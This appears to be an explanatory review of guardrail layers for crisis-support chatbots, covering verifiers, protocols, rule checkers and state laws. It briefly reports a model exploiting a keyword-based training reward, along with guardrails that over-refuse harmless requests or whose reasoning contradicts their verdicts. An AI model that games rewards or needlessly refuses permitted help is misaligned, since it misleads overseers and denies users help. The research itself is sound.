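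Their own model, Arbiter, changes both the reasoning and the training. It first writes the best case that a message is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and compares the two before giving a verdict. For "I want to end it," it would have to argue first that the user means their marriage, then that they mean their life. This reasoning is short, with up to 24 tokens for each argument and 40 for the comparison. In training, the team averaged the errors separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts of the output, and gave the verdict ten times the weight of the reasoning.

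With both changes, Arbiter beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, usually by one to four points. The new training method probably accounts for most of that gain. When the team applied the same method to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Arbiter still scored higher in seven of the nine combinations, but mostly by less than 1.5 points. They did not try the method on a model without reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of better training.

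F1 scores also hide large differences in false-alarm rates. The version of Arbiter trained on the WildGuardMix dataset wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless prompts on XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. On Aegis 2.0, the same version wrongly flags 38.5% of safe prompts, yet its F1 score there is 81.9%. A verifier that wrongly flags that many safe prompts would be of little use for correcting a detector's false alarms.

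### When false alarms must be very rare

When most messages are harmless, a classifier's average score matters less than how many risky messages it catches while raising almost no false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this at Apple by running the same models with reasoning on and off. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" in its verdict, then raised the threshold for flagging a text until the model wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts.

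The main safety classifier was a Llama model trained on examples of reasoning. With reasoning on and the usual threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When wrong flags were limited to 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning on and 40.0% with reasoning off. Overall accuracy was higher with reasoning on, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version that does worse under a strict limit.

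The confidence scores explain this. Without reasoning, the classifier gave many doubtful cases a middling score, and a higher threshold could screen them out. Reasoning pushed nearly all scores toward 0 or 1, including those for wrong verdicts. In one example, the model initially gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold high enough to remove an error like that would also remove most of the correct flags.

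This finding applies only partly to a second-stage verifier. In the Aegis test, the detector flagged 10% of safe messages and the pass-gate confirmed about 16% of those, which gives a combined false-positive rate of 1.6%. To reach 1%, the pass-gate would have to confirm no more than one false flag in ten. That is much easier than meeting a 1% limit on all messages, and Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning does better when the limit is looser. But the detector has already misclassified the safe messages that reach a verifier, so they should be harder than average to judge. None of these studies measured the effect of reasoning on messages that a detector had already flagged.

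Overconfidence is still a problem, because a developer whose reasoning verifier confirms too many flags can't count on fixing it with a higher threshold and may have to rewrite the policy or change the model. Asking the model to state its confidence in words doesn't solve this. At the 1% limit, this method caught no unsafe texts on several of the Apple team's datasets. Combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked better and kept most of the advantages of both.

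### Reasons that do not match the verdict

A reasoning verifier also leaves a written explanation, which a clinic might want to read after the pass-gate wrongly dismisses a flag. The explanation is useful only if the verdict follows from it, and Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that the verdict often does not. Some guardrails identify a harmful intention in their reasoning but then label the text safe, which the team calls under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the guardrail labels the text unsafe. In a crisis, under-enforcement would be the worse failure, because the verifier would dismiss a danger it had just described.

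Islam and colleagues found a similar gap in Arbiter when they had two people check 200 examples of its reasoning. The comparison of the two arguments agreed with the final label only about 85% of the time. One likely cause is the training data. The model wrote its comparisons without knowing the correct label, and the team then attached that label even when the comparison pointed the other way. Other teams, including Sreedhar and colleagues and Li and colleagues, avoided this by showing the correct label to the model that wrote the explanations. This makes the explanations fit the label, but it also trains the verifier on arguments written to justify an answer the model had already been given.

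Wang and colleagues also showed a teacher model the correct label, but then filtered its explanations. An evaluator model scored each explanation for whether it applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it, and the team kept only those with a high combined score. They then identified the parts of the network most involved in writing the reasoning and in choosing the verdict, and trained the model to keep the relation between those parts close to the one in its most consistent examples.

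The resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 81.6% on five benchmarks of user prompts, compared with 80.8% for GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guardrail of similar size. On five benchmarks of model replies, the scores were 81.7% and 81.2%. Most of the gain over the untrained model came from the filtered explanations. Without the second step, F1 on prompts was half a point lower, and the consistency score fell from 9.39 to 9.11. Both kinds of mismatch became less common. But an evaluator model assigned the consistency scores, and the team acknowledges that people need to check these scores further.

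A verifier can also misread a message and reason consistently from that mistake to the wrong verdict. When Wang and colleagues applied a common alternative method, direct preference optimization, to the same model, its explanations matched its verdicts better than ConsisGuard's did (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts), but its F1 score was almost a point lower. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can also contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

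If a simple check finds that the reasoning describes a current danger but the verdict dismisses the flag, the guardrail can still treat the flag as confirmed or have the chatbot ask a clarifying question. This check would not catch a mistaken explanation that agrees with its verdict. To find those mistakes, someone has to compare a sample of dismissed flags with the conversations.

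## Writing the protocol and using it to steer the reply

After a flag is confirmed, the chatbot could still reply in several ways. If a user has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, it could give a hotline number, ask a question, refuse to answer or offer advice about sleep. The protocol specifies in advance how the chatbot should reply, and the guardrail then has to get the response model to follow it.

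### What a protocol has to cover

A usable protocol covers what triggers it, what the reply must and must not contain, what to do when the signal is unclear, and when the chatbot can return to ordinary conversation. Areias and colleagues wrote two directives, which are protocols written as prompt instructions. The table sorts their contents under these headings. 988 is the phone number of the US suicide and crisis line.

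| | Self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or future risk, including active or passive suicidal thoughts, planning, worsening self-harm, questions about methods, and ambiguous remarks with signs of intent | Present or future threats, violent thoughts about identifiable people, talk of weapons together with a target, coercive control, and abuse or neglect of dependents |
| Required | Empathy, an explicit statement of concern about safety, a crisis line such as 988 if danger is imminent, and continued support afterwards | Calm language, crisis resources and de-escalation once the risk is confirmed, and emergency services if danger is imminent |
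| Prohibited | Minimizing, normalizing or dismissing the thoughts, or ending the conversation | Judgmental language, and investigative questions about names, places or times |
| Unclear signal | Ask for clarification before escalating | Ask about current or future risk without investigating |
| Return to ordinary conversation | No rule | No rule |

The team drew on established clinical tools, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which measures how far suicidal thoughts have progressed, and the Stanley-Brown Safety Plan, a list of coping steps and contacts that a patient prepares for a crisis. The directives include little of either. The self-harm directive has no instruction to ask about a suicide plan or to help the user make a safety plan, so the response model must rely on its training for those steps.

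The directive also treats a question about suicide methods as a trigger but does not forbid the model to answer it. GPT-5-chat would probably refuse anyway, but a clinic using an open-weight model that is less likely to refuse should write the ban into the protocol.

Harm to others is harder to cover with one set of instructions, because the same category includes a father who says he hits his child and a teenager whose father hits them. Areias and colleagues therefore added separate instructions for abuse and neglect. The reply should put the endangered person's safety first and point to protective services. The chatbot should not try to determine whether abuse took place, because it cannot establish the facts and a user who feels interrogated may stop talking.

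Neither directive specifies when the special response should end, although the psychologists who rated the conversations had to judge its timing. They counted returning to ordinary dialogue too soon as under-escalation, and when they separately rated rapport, they considered whether the chatbot returned when it was clinically appropriate. A clinic could write its own rule, such as letting the chatbot move on once the user has said they are in no immediate danger, knows whom to contact, and has changed the subject themselves.

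Business protocols need the same parts. Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days. The trigger is a request for a refund. If the request is late, the reply must give the deadline and offer store credit, and it must not promise cash. If the customer has several orders, the chatbot asks which one they mean. The protocol ends when the customer accepts the credit or a human agent takes over. The shop has an advantage over the clinic because a program can look up the date of an order, whereas no database records whether a user is suicidal.

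### Adding the directive and keeping it active

For the first reply, the layer only has to add the directive for the confirmed category to the prompt. For later replies, Areias and colleagues use short-term tracking of the conversation's state, which keeps the guidance in place while the risk continues without restarting the crisis response. If the layer added the directive only when a new message raised a flag, a user who answered a safety question with "I don't know" might not raise one, and the guidance would disappear when it mattered most. A user who kept talking about suicide would raise a flag every time, and the chatbot might repeat the same concern and phone number in every reply.

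They describe this tracking only in outline. One way to build it is to keep a small record outside the model that lists the type of risk, the turn at which the pass-gate confirmed it, and the required elements the chatbot has already delivered. The model gets the full directive for the first reply and a shorter one for later replies. The shorter one might tell it to stay with the safety concern and not to repeat the crisis number unless the danger increases.

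An invented continuation of the earlier example shows the difference this can make. The user with a failing marriage writes, "I want to end it." The chatbot asks what they mean, and the user answers, "Not the marriage. Me. I think about it most nights."

Without a directive, the response model might write: "I'm so sorry you're hurting. The end of a marriage can feel like the end of everything, but many people come out of it stronger. It may help to keep a regular bedtime and write your thoughts down. A therapist could support you too." The reply is kind and mentions professional help, but it doesn't address the user's talk of dying. It would probably count as under-escalation by the psychologists' criteria.

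With the directive, the model might write: "Thank you for telling me. Having those thoughts night after night sounds exhausting, and I'm worried about your safety. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight?" The directive makes offering the crisis line depend on whether the danger is imminent. The model can't judge that without asking, so it has reason to ask even though the directive doesn't prescribe the question.

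Suppose the user replies, "Not tonight. My sister is staying over." The shorter directive is now in the prompt, and the model responds, "I'm glad she's there. Could you tell her what you've just told me? If anything changes before morning, you can call or text 988." If the user then wants to talk about custody of the children, the chatbot can discuss that, and the record is kept in case the risk returns.

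### Refusals, stock messages and risk notes

Injection is one of several ways to change the reply after a flag. These methods differ mainly in how much of the wording they leave to the response model, and therefore in how a false alarm affects the user.

| Method | Where the wording comes from | Likely effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | The developer, in advance | The user gets no answer |
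| Canned message | The developer, in advance | The user gets crisis text they don't need |
| Short risk note | The response model, given a reason for concern | The model may answer normally or be too cautious |
| Injected directive | The response model, given instructions | The reply may contain unneeded concern or questions |
| Program that tracks phases | The response model, within the limits of the current phase | The conversation may be stuck in the wrong phase |

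A clinician can approve every word of a canned message, and the phone number will always be correct. But the message can't respond to anything the user has said, and the formulaic replies that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found in general-purpose chatbots show how little this helps a person in crisis.

The short risk note comes from Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. Their guardian model does not block a risky message. It writes a label and a brief explanation, and the layer attaches both to the message before the response model answers:

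x′ = [Risk = c; Explanation = e] ∥ x

y = f(x′)

In the formula, x is the user's message, c is the label, e is the explanation, and f is the response model. The symbol ∥ means that the layer joins the two pieces of text. The reply y still comes from the response model, which can follow its own developer's rules on what to answer. The formula puts the note before the message, but the team's published prompt template puts it after.

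To train the guardian, GuardAdvisor, the team collected more than 208,000 examples from over 55 public datasets. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, and GPT-4o-mini removed those that did not match their labels. Some harmless examples also carry a warning. For example, a request for live weather raises a concern about honesty because the response model may not have the data, and a message full of typos raises a concern about robustness.

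Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate these examples, which made it overcautious. It handled 97.8% of harmful inputs correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the output had a single correct label and a consistent explanation, and 0 otherwise. An earlier reward that only matched keywords had been easy to exploit. In one example, the model labeled a request for bars that skip age checks as harmless, then explained at length why it was harmful. The final version handled 95.1% of harmless inputs correctly, but its accuracy on harmful ones fell to 86.0%. It averaged 90.5%, about the same as IBM's Granite Guardian, which outputs only a label.

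The team then compared GPT-4o-mini's replies with and without the notes. An LLM judge preferred the reply with the note in 63.1% of robustness cases and the original in 34.3%. For honesty, the figures were 68.8% and 28.0%. However, notes from a strong general-purpose model can make replies worse. When GPT-4o wrote the notes for the robustness cases, the judge preferred the original replies 59.1% of the time and those with notes 39.5%.

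All the prompts in this comparison were harmless. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the notes made replies to harmful prompts safer, and their only evidence that the notes prevent needless refusals in actual replies is two worked examples.

A risk note also seems a poor fit for a suicidal user, because it explains what is worrying about a message but not what a good reply would contain. Huang and colleagues expect a specific explanation to make the opening words of a refusal more likely. In a crisis, that could produce the refusal that the protocol is meant to prevent.

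### Why a directive does not bind the model

The response model can ignore both injected directives and risk notes. The directive is only one part of the prompt, and a long conversation about something else, or a user who writes "Please don't give me a hotline number," may pull the reply in another direction. In the test by Areias and colleagues, psychologists' ratings implied that roughly one in eight risky conversations still lacked a proper escalation with the layer on, though late or missed detection may explain some of these failures.

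Huang and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let β be the highest probability that the response model gives an unsafe reply despite the advice. Then:

risk with advice ≤ risk with a fixed refusal + β × probability of a flag

If the guardian flags 2% of messages and the model disregards 3% of the notes, the advice adds at most 6 unsafe replies per 10,000 messages compared with refusing every flagged message. The team argues that clear explanations make β very small, but they base this on how models choose words, not on measurements. They also point out that a developer can reduce β to zero by forcing the model to begin with a refusal, though the reply is then a fixed refusal again and the benefit of giving advice is lost.

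A developer can estimate β by running N flagged conversations and counting the failures. Huang and colleagues add a margin for chance, where δ is the accepted probability that the resulting limit is too low:

β ≤ measured failure rate + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N)

With 500 tests, no failures and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 6%. This formula is very cautious when failures are rare, and an exact calculation for the same result gives about 0.6%. Both limits apply only to the average failure rate over conversations like those in the test, so a particular kind of message could still make the model fail to follow the directive nearly every time.

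### Moving the protocol into code

In the 2026 position paper *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, Devilee, Yu and colleagues conclude that therapeutic rules should not depend on a prompt at all. They argue that models can reinterpret earlier instructions or gradually give them less weight as a conversation goes on, and that each reply may still sound supportive while the treatment drifts off course. In their proposed design, Protocol-Guided Dialogue, a program outside the model tracks the current phase of a therapy and determines what the model may do in that phase.

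The example protocol is Competitive Memory Training (COMET), a form of cognitive behavioral therapy that strengthens positive memories to compete with a person's negative view of themselves. It has seven phases in a fixed order.

| Phase | What the user works on | Limits on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Negative beliefs about themselves | Reflect and summarize, without reframing or challenging |
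| 2. Positive self-representation | Positive memories and self-talk | Avoid links to difficult situations |
| 3. Strengthening | More vivid memories, through imagery and music | Watch for distress |
| 4. Embodiment | Posture and facial expression | Keep the language concrete and brief |
| 5. Counter-conditioning | Positive memories paired with situations that cause insecurity | Begin only if criteria are met, and stop if distress escalates |
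| 6. Attention training | Attention to positive things | Interrupt rumination with short, repeated prompts |
| 7. Transfer | Practice in daily life | Consolidate what the user has learned and define when the work is complete |

The program has four levels of control. Level 0 sets the system's overall role and when it must stop. Level 1 sets the actions permitted in each phase, and level 2 sets the criteria for moving to the next phase. At level 3, the program logs its decisions so people can check them later.

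Suppose a teenager in phase 2 brings up being laughed at in class. A model with only a general prompt might explore the incident, which sounds caring but focuses on a painful situation before the teenager has built positive memories to set against it. Under Protocol-Guided Dialogue, the program keeps the conversation in phase 2. The model can acknowledge the incident and return to a good memory, but it can't begin the phase 5 exercise until the program allows it.

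Code can enforce that last rule because the program alone decides which phase is active. It has less control over what happens within a phase. The model may not follow an instruction such as "Avoid reframing" unless another component checks the reply. The program also relies on a person or a model to judge, from what the user writes, whether the user has met the criteria for moving on. The shop's refund rule avoids this problem because its main criterion is a date.

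Devilee and colleagues report no experiment, but *Designing a safe generative AI-powered chat assistance system for mental health* (Okike, Eche and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar system. The app, Tapaway, guides users through Emotional Freedom Techniques, in which people tap points on the body while thinking about something distressing. A controller moves the conversation through ten states, plus a terminal state for crises. The team tested the app with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 29 synthetic cases. GPT-4o followed the protocol best, so the controller did not fully determine the model's behavior. The system missed none of the ten crisis cases, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. The test compared models rather than designs, so it doesn't show whether the controller works better than a prompt.

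Tighter control makes a chatbot less flexible. Devilee and colleagues accept that rigid limits can exclude a suitable reply, and that young people may abandon a chatbot that feels too directive. They argue that effective therapy already depends on guided steps, and that the program should regulate when and how its limits apply while the model adapts the language and tone. But if a user in phase 3 writes that their grandmother died this morning, the system has to recognize that the exercise should wait, and a programmer won't have anticipated every such case. Devilee and colleagues also acknowledge that following a protocol faithfully does not guarantee that the therapy works.

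In a crisis protocol, it makes sense for the program to insert whatever must always be present and correct, such as the phone number, and to keep the record of the risk. The model can write the parts that depend on what the user has said, under a directive that it will usually follow.

### Who writes protocols and what the law requires

The AI researchers and clinical psychologists who wrote the pass-gate's prompt also wrote the directives. In their 2025 conceptual paper, *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, Boit and Patil want clinicians and ethicists involved from the earliest stage of development through deployment. A protocol still reflects the judgment of the particular people who wrote it. The five psychologists who rated replies for Areias and colleagues agreed only moderately on whether an escalation was appropriate.

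Some operators must now keep a protocol by law. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so the shop's refund bot would not need a crisis protocol. A companion chatbot may engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

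From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they issued. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's General Business Law imposes a similar duty (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). An AI companion must have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, and it must refer the user to a crisis service when it detects either. Neither state requires the protocol to cover threats against other people, so the second directive by Areias and colleagues goes beyond these provisions.

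Their self-harm directive, however, may fall short of both laws. It calls for a crisis line only when danger is imminent, but the laws require a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The user in the invented exchange should have received a referral with the first reply, before the chatbot knew whether they were in danger that night. An operator could keep the clinical directive and have the program show the referral separately. The California count is also a flawed measure of safety, because a chatbot that shows a hotline number after every dark joke will report more referrals than one that responds well.

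Other states have followed, and 12 had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Washington's law takes effect in January 2027 and, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, also requires protocols to identify eating disorders. A detector with only MindGuard's three categories would not be enough there.

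California and New York both passed stricter laws for minors in 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California's SB 1119, signed in September, requires safety plans for chatbots and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert to a parent is much harder to take back than a clarifying question. In the earlier example, where one message in a hundred was risky, nearly two out of three flags were false even after the pass-gate had checked them. An operator that sent an alert for every such flag would alarm many families needlessly, and some teenagers would probably stop confiding in the chatbot. The protocol therefore needs a separate, stricter trigger for alerts.

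New York's governor signed the state's new law in October 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the existing protocol duty and bars twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors and users whose age the operator has not checked. These include output that promotes or facilitates suicide, and any unprompted question about the user's emotions that goes beyond a direct response to what they wrote. A question about suicide after an ambiguous remark should count as a direct response, but the wording leaves room for doubt. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told LaCasse that the prohibitions are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined".

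The law also bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it obtained more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. For minors, the record that keeps a directive active would apparently have to expire within twelve hours. If a 16-year-old disclosed a suicide plan on Monday evening, the chatbot could not use that disclosure in Wednesday's conversation.

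## Checking and rewriting the finished reply

Since the response model may not follow a directive, some guardrails also check the draft before the user sees it. The user has to wait until the whole draft has passed, and a draft that fails has to be fixed or replaced.

### The rewrite loop

Published designs use different parts of the following loop.

1. The response model drafts a reply, and the layer holds it back.
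2. A verifier compares the draft with the protocol.
3. If the draft passes, the layer sends it to the user.
4. If fixed text can mend the fault, such as a missing phone number, a program adds the text and sends the reply.
5. For any other fault, the layer puts the broken rule and the reason for the failure into the response model's prompt. The model writes a new draft, which goes back to step 2.
6. After a set number of failed drafts, the layer sends a fixed message.

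Steps 4 and 5 suit different faults. In *Bridging the Safety Gap*, Han, Avestimehr and He (2025) describe a pipeline that uses both. When a reply contains dangerous links, ordinary code edits it without a language model, and this code handled every link in their test correctly. Invented facts are harder to correct. One model detects them and explains what is wrong, and a second uses the explanation to rewrite the answer. The second model was 80.7% accurate.

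Every new draft also gives the verifier another chance to miss a fault. Suppose a response model keeps writing bad drafts, and the verifier misses 10% of them at random. With one draft, the user gets a bad reply 10% of the time. With up to three, this rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Limiting the number of drafts therefore makes the loop safer as well as faster.

Lyu and colleagues leave out step 5, so their layer checks each reply once and never prompts the response model for another. The most interesting part of the layer is how it reaches a verdict.

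### Four checks settled by two clinicians

The team drafted four checks from published guidelines. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the team, then corrected and finalized them.

| Check | A reply fails if | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The message signals a crisis or the conversation concerns self-injury, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Replaces the reply with a message that gives crisis resources |
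| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional | Keeps the reply and adds a line of referral |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Replaces the reply |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-injury or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behavior | Replaces the reply |

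If a reply fails several checks, and some call for replacing it while others call for adding a line, the replacement overrides the added line. If several checks call for a replacement, their order in the table determines which message the user gets.

Severity depends first on four crisis signals. These are thoughts of harming oneself or someone else (or steps toward it), acute despair about one's life, a mention of lethal means, and a question about quantities of medication. Any one of them makes the severity "crisis". Otherwise, severity is the higher of two grades, each running from none to high:

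severity = max(distress, impairment in daily life)

The rules are deliberately literal. "Call a crisis line" doesn't satisfy the first check, because the reply must contain one of the two US numbers. A reply warning that 1,200 calories a day is too low fails the fourth check, because it contains a number. The clinicians chose to keep that cautious reading.

The team also changed the rules when cases exposed a gap. During a pilot, one message led them to ask whether self-injury without suicidal intent should require a crisis number. One clinician decided in writing that it should, but that disordered eating should not, and the team added this decision to the first check. They then applied the new rule to facts already extracted from 294 conversations. Five verdicts changed, all from a pass to a replacement.

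### From sixteen facts to a verdict

The checks use seven facts about the user's message and nine about the reply. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, is asked for all sixteen in one call. The program then replaces one of its answers with the result of a text search for 988 or 911.

If the model can't determine a fact, the program fills in the more cautious value. The researchers chose this fail-closed default without evidence that it catches crises another default would miss. The clinicians agreed to keep it even after seeing how many harmless exchanges it blocked.

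The checker uses only one message and one reply. Suppose, then, that the user with the failing marriage writes, "I want to end my life, not just the marriage. I think about it most nights." The response model gives the kind but evasive reply from the earlier example, which recommends a regular bedtime and mentions that a therapist could help. A correct set of facts would look like this:

| Fact | This exchange | Value if unclear |
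|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of harm, or steps toward it | Yes | Yes |
| Acute despair about life | No | Yes |
| Mention of lethal means | No | Yes |
| Question about medication quantity | No | Yes |
| Distress | High | High |
| Impairment in daily life | Unclear, so high | High |
| Self-injury or disordered eating as the context | Neither | Self-injury |
| Any crisis resource in the reply | No | No |
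| 988 or 911 in the reply | No | No |
| Referral to a professional | Yes | No |
| Medication named | No | Yes |
| Dose given | No | Yes |
| Instructions for taking medication | No | Yes |
| Numeric target | No | Yes |
| Harmful behavior affirmed | No | Yes |
| Emotion validated | Yes | No |

The first fact sets the severity to "crisis". The reply contains neither number, so it fails the crisis check. It mentions a therapist, so it passes the referral check, and the other two checks don't apply. The layer replaces the reply and records which check failed and which fact it filled in by default.

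The better reply from the same example, which included a direct question about suicide, contains no crisis number and no referral, so it fails two checks, while the evasive reply failed one. If the response model had added "You can call or text 988" to the evasive reply, that reply would have passed, even though it still doesn't address what the user said. The checker can establish that a reply contains certain things and omits others, but not that it is a good answer to this person. Lyu and colleagues say that passing the checks does not establish general clinical safety. They did not evaluate their replacement messages and referral line, which are placeholders.

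### What the solver proves

The team checked the rules with Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. To prove a property of the rules, Z3 searches for a combination of facts that would violate it. If none exists, the property always holds.

Lyu and colleagues proved seven properties this way. Five concern severity. For example, moderate distress and moderate impairment together never count as high severity. The sixth states exactly when a reply fails the crisis check, and the seventh confirms the exception for disordered eating when there is no crisis signal. A separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each one leads to a single verdict and that a reply passes only if it fails no check.

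Ordinary code applies the rules during conversations, and the solver is needed again only when someone changes the rules. A clinician who edits one rule can find out within seconds whether the edit has broken one of these properties.

The proof covers only the step from facts to verdict. Suppose a user asks how many tablets would be dangerous, and the model wrongly answers "no" to every question about a crisis. The program would then apply the rules correctly and could still pass a reply with no crisis number. The fail-closed default wouldn't help, because it applies only when the model leaves a fact undetermined.

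Such errors do occur. The clinicians labeled the crisis check relevant to 18 of 94 messages and not relevant to the other 76. The extracted facts signaled a crisis in 15 of the 18 and in 30 of the 76. The labels are only a rough guide, since they record whether the check was relevant and not what the facts were. The text search can also fail, because a reply that says "Don't bother with 988" still contains the number.

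The same limit applies to other guardrails that use formal proof. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or databases. It uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check each proposed action against a policy. Its guarantees hold only if the formal policy is right and the inputs can be trusted.

### The same model as a judge

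A simpler approach is to give a language model the rules and ask it for a verdict. Lyu and colleagues tested this with the same Llama model they used to extract facts. They gave this LLM judge the full text of the rules and had it assess 294 exchanges from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' public dataset.

The judge and the rule checker reached the same verdict on only 104 of the 294 exchanges, or 35.4%. The judge gave identical verdicts in three runs, so chance variation does not explain the disagreement. The two methods agreed 95.2% of the time on the medication check but 48.6% on the crisis check.

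Most of the clearest errors involved crisis numbers. Of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, the judge flagged 55 as needing a crisis resource. When the team used the same model to extract facts, it found a recognized resource in 54 of those 55. The model could evidently find the number but did not use it when applying the rule. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the rule checker had the text search result.

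After an error like this, a rewrite loop would instruct the response model to add a number that was already there. Each new draft would probably fail for the same reason, until the attempts ran out and the user got the fixed message.

When asked to give reasons, the judge still marked 54 of the replies that had a resource as lacking one. Giving reasons did help with the non-reinforcement check, where failures fell from 106 under the original judge to 35. One of the researchers reviewed 20 of the original 106 failures and found neither a numeric target nor an affirmation of the behavior in 19 of them.

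The rule checker was no more accurate overall than the judge. Of the 81 exchanges that the clinicians labeled as not violating the crisis check, it wrongly flagged 39 (48.1%), while the judge wrongly flagged 23 (28.4%). Each missed 2 of the 13 violations. The labels are also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed only moderately on when the crisis check was relevant (a kappa of 0.59) and usually settled disagreements by using the more experienced clinician's label.

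The rule checker lets developers trace its mistakes. When the team added some randomness to the model's answers, the checker's verdict changed on 37 exchanges and the judge's on 30. A developer could trace each of the checker's changes to particular facts and so know which question to reword. The judge's changes gave no similar indication of what to fix. Whether these records help an outside auditor find and correct errors is still untested.

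### Rules that work with probabilities

The fail-closed default adds to the checker's false alarms. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the uncertainty about each fact instead. Their guardrail takes a draft and estimates how likely each of 16 statements about the exchange is to be true, such as "the response refuses". It compares the probabilities that a language model gives to the words "True" and "False":

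p = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False))

A program written in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities, then combines these values. In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the draft reply was a refusal. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. The product, about 0.54, is the probability of a needless refusal. It was above the threshold of 0.5, so the program recommended a helpful answer, and the response model wrote one. If a rule about unsafe help had also passed the threshold, it would have taken priority.

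Multiplying the scores can also hide a problem, because two statements that are each 70% likely combine to only 49% and the rule doesn't take effect. The choice of threshold matters even more because these scores, like a detector's raw scores, are not true probabilities.

The team tested PL-Guard on all 450 prompts in XSTest, 200 harmful and 250 harmless. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, wrote the drafts and served as the judge in the comparison. A separate model scored the final replies.

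| Method | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| LLM judge, then rewrite | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies than the judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. Chatterji and colleagues consider a harmful reply worse than a needless refusal, though that is less clear for a support chatbot.

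The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logical rules, because the two methods also used different rewrite prompts. The judge's prompt included the policy and the earlier draft, while PL-Guard's included only the user's request, the rule probabilities and the recommended action. A model that isn't given its earlier draft may be less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes, whichever method produced the verdict.

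Making the rules more detailed, from 4 statements to 16, reduced harmful help from 2.0% to 0.5%, but using 24 made no further difference. As with the rule checker, sound logic can't correct a wrong input. When a user asked how to get another person's official record, the model estimated only a 6% probability that the request was harmful, so the program recommended keeping the draft. The final reply directed the user to the appropriate government office. The test counted this as a failure, though Chatterji and colleagues think it was arguably safe. They also warn that the response model may ignore the recommendation, and PL-Guard doesn't check the new reply.

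### Checking business rules

Formal rules suit the shop's refund policy better, since it depends mainly on a date. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into logical rules.

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first translate the exchange into logical statements, and an SMT solver then tests those statements against the rules. The solver runs on every reply. The share of models that agree on a translation serves as a confidence score, and the company decides how much agreement to require.

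The shop gives no cash refunds after 30 days. Suppose a customer writes that they bought a lamp six weeks ago, and the draft promises their money back. The translation would be "days since purchase = 42" and "cash refund = true". The solver finds that these contradict the rule and returns the rule along with the result. The service can return seven results, shown here with examples from the shop.

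| Result | Example | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The draft refuses cash for the lamp | Send the reply |
| Invalid | The draft promises cash for the lamp | Rewrite it using the broken rule |
| Satisfiable | The draft promises cash, but nobody has mentioned a date | Add the missing condition or ask the customer |
| Impossible | The customer gives two different purchase dates | Ask the customer which is right |
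| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree on whether "money back" includes store credit | Ask what the customer means |
| Too complex | The question involves too many conditions | Break it into parts or send a fallback message |
| No translations | The reply is about opening hours | Send it unchecked or use another filter |

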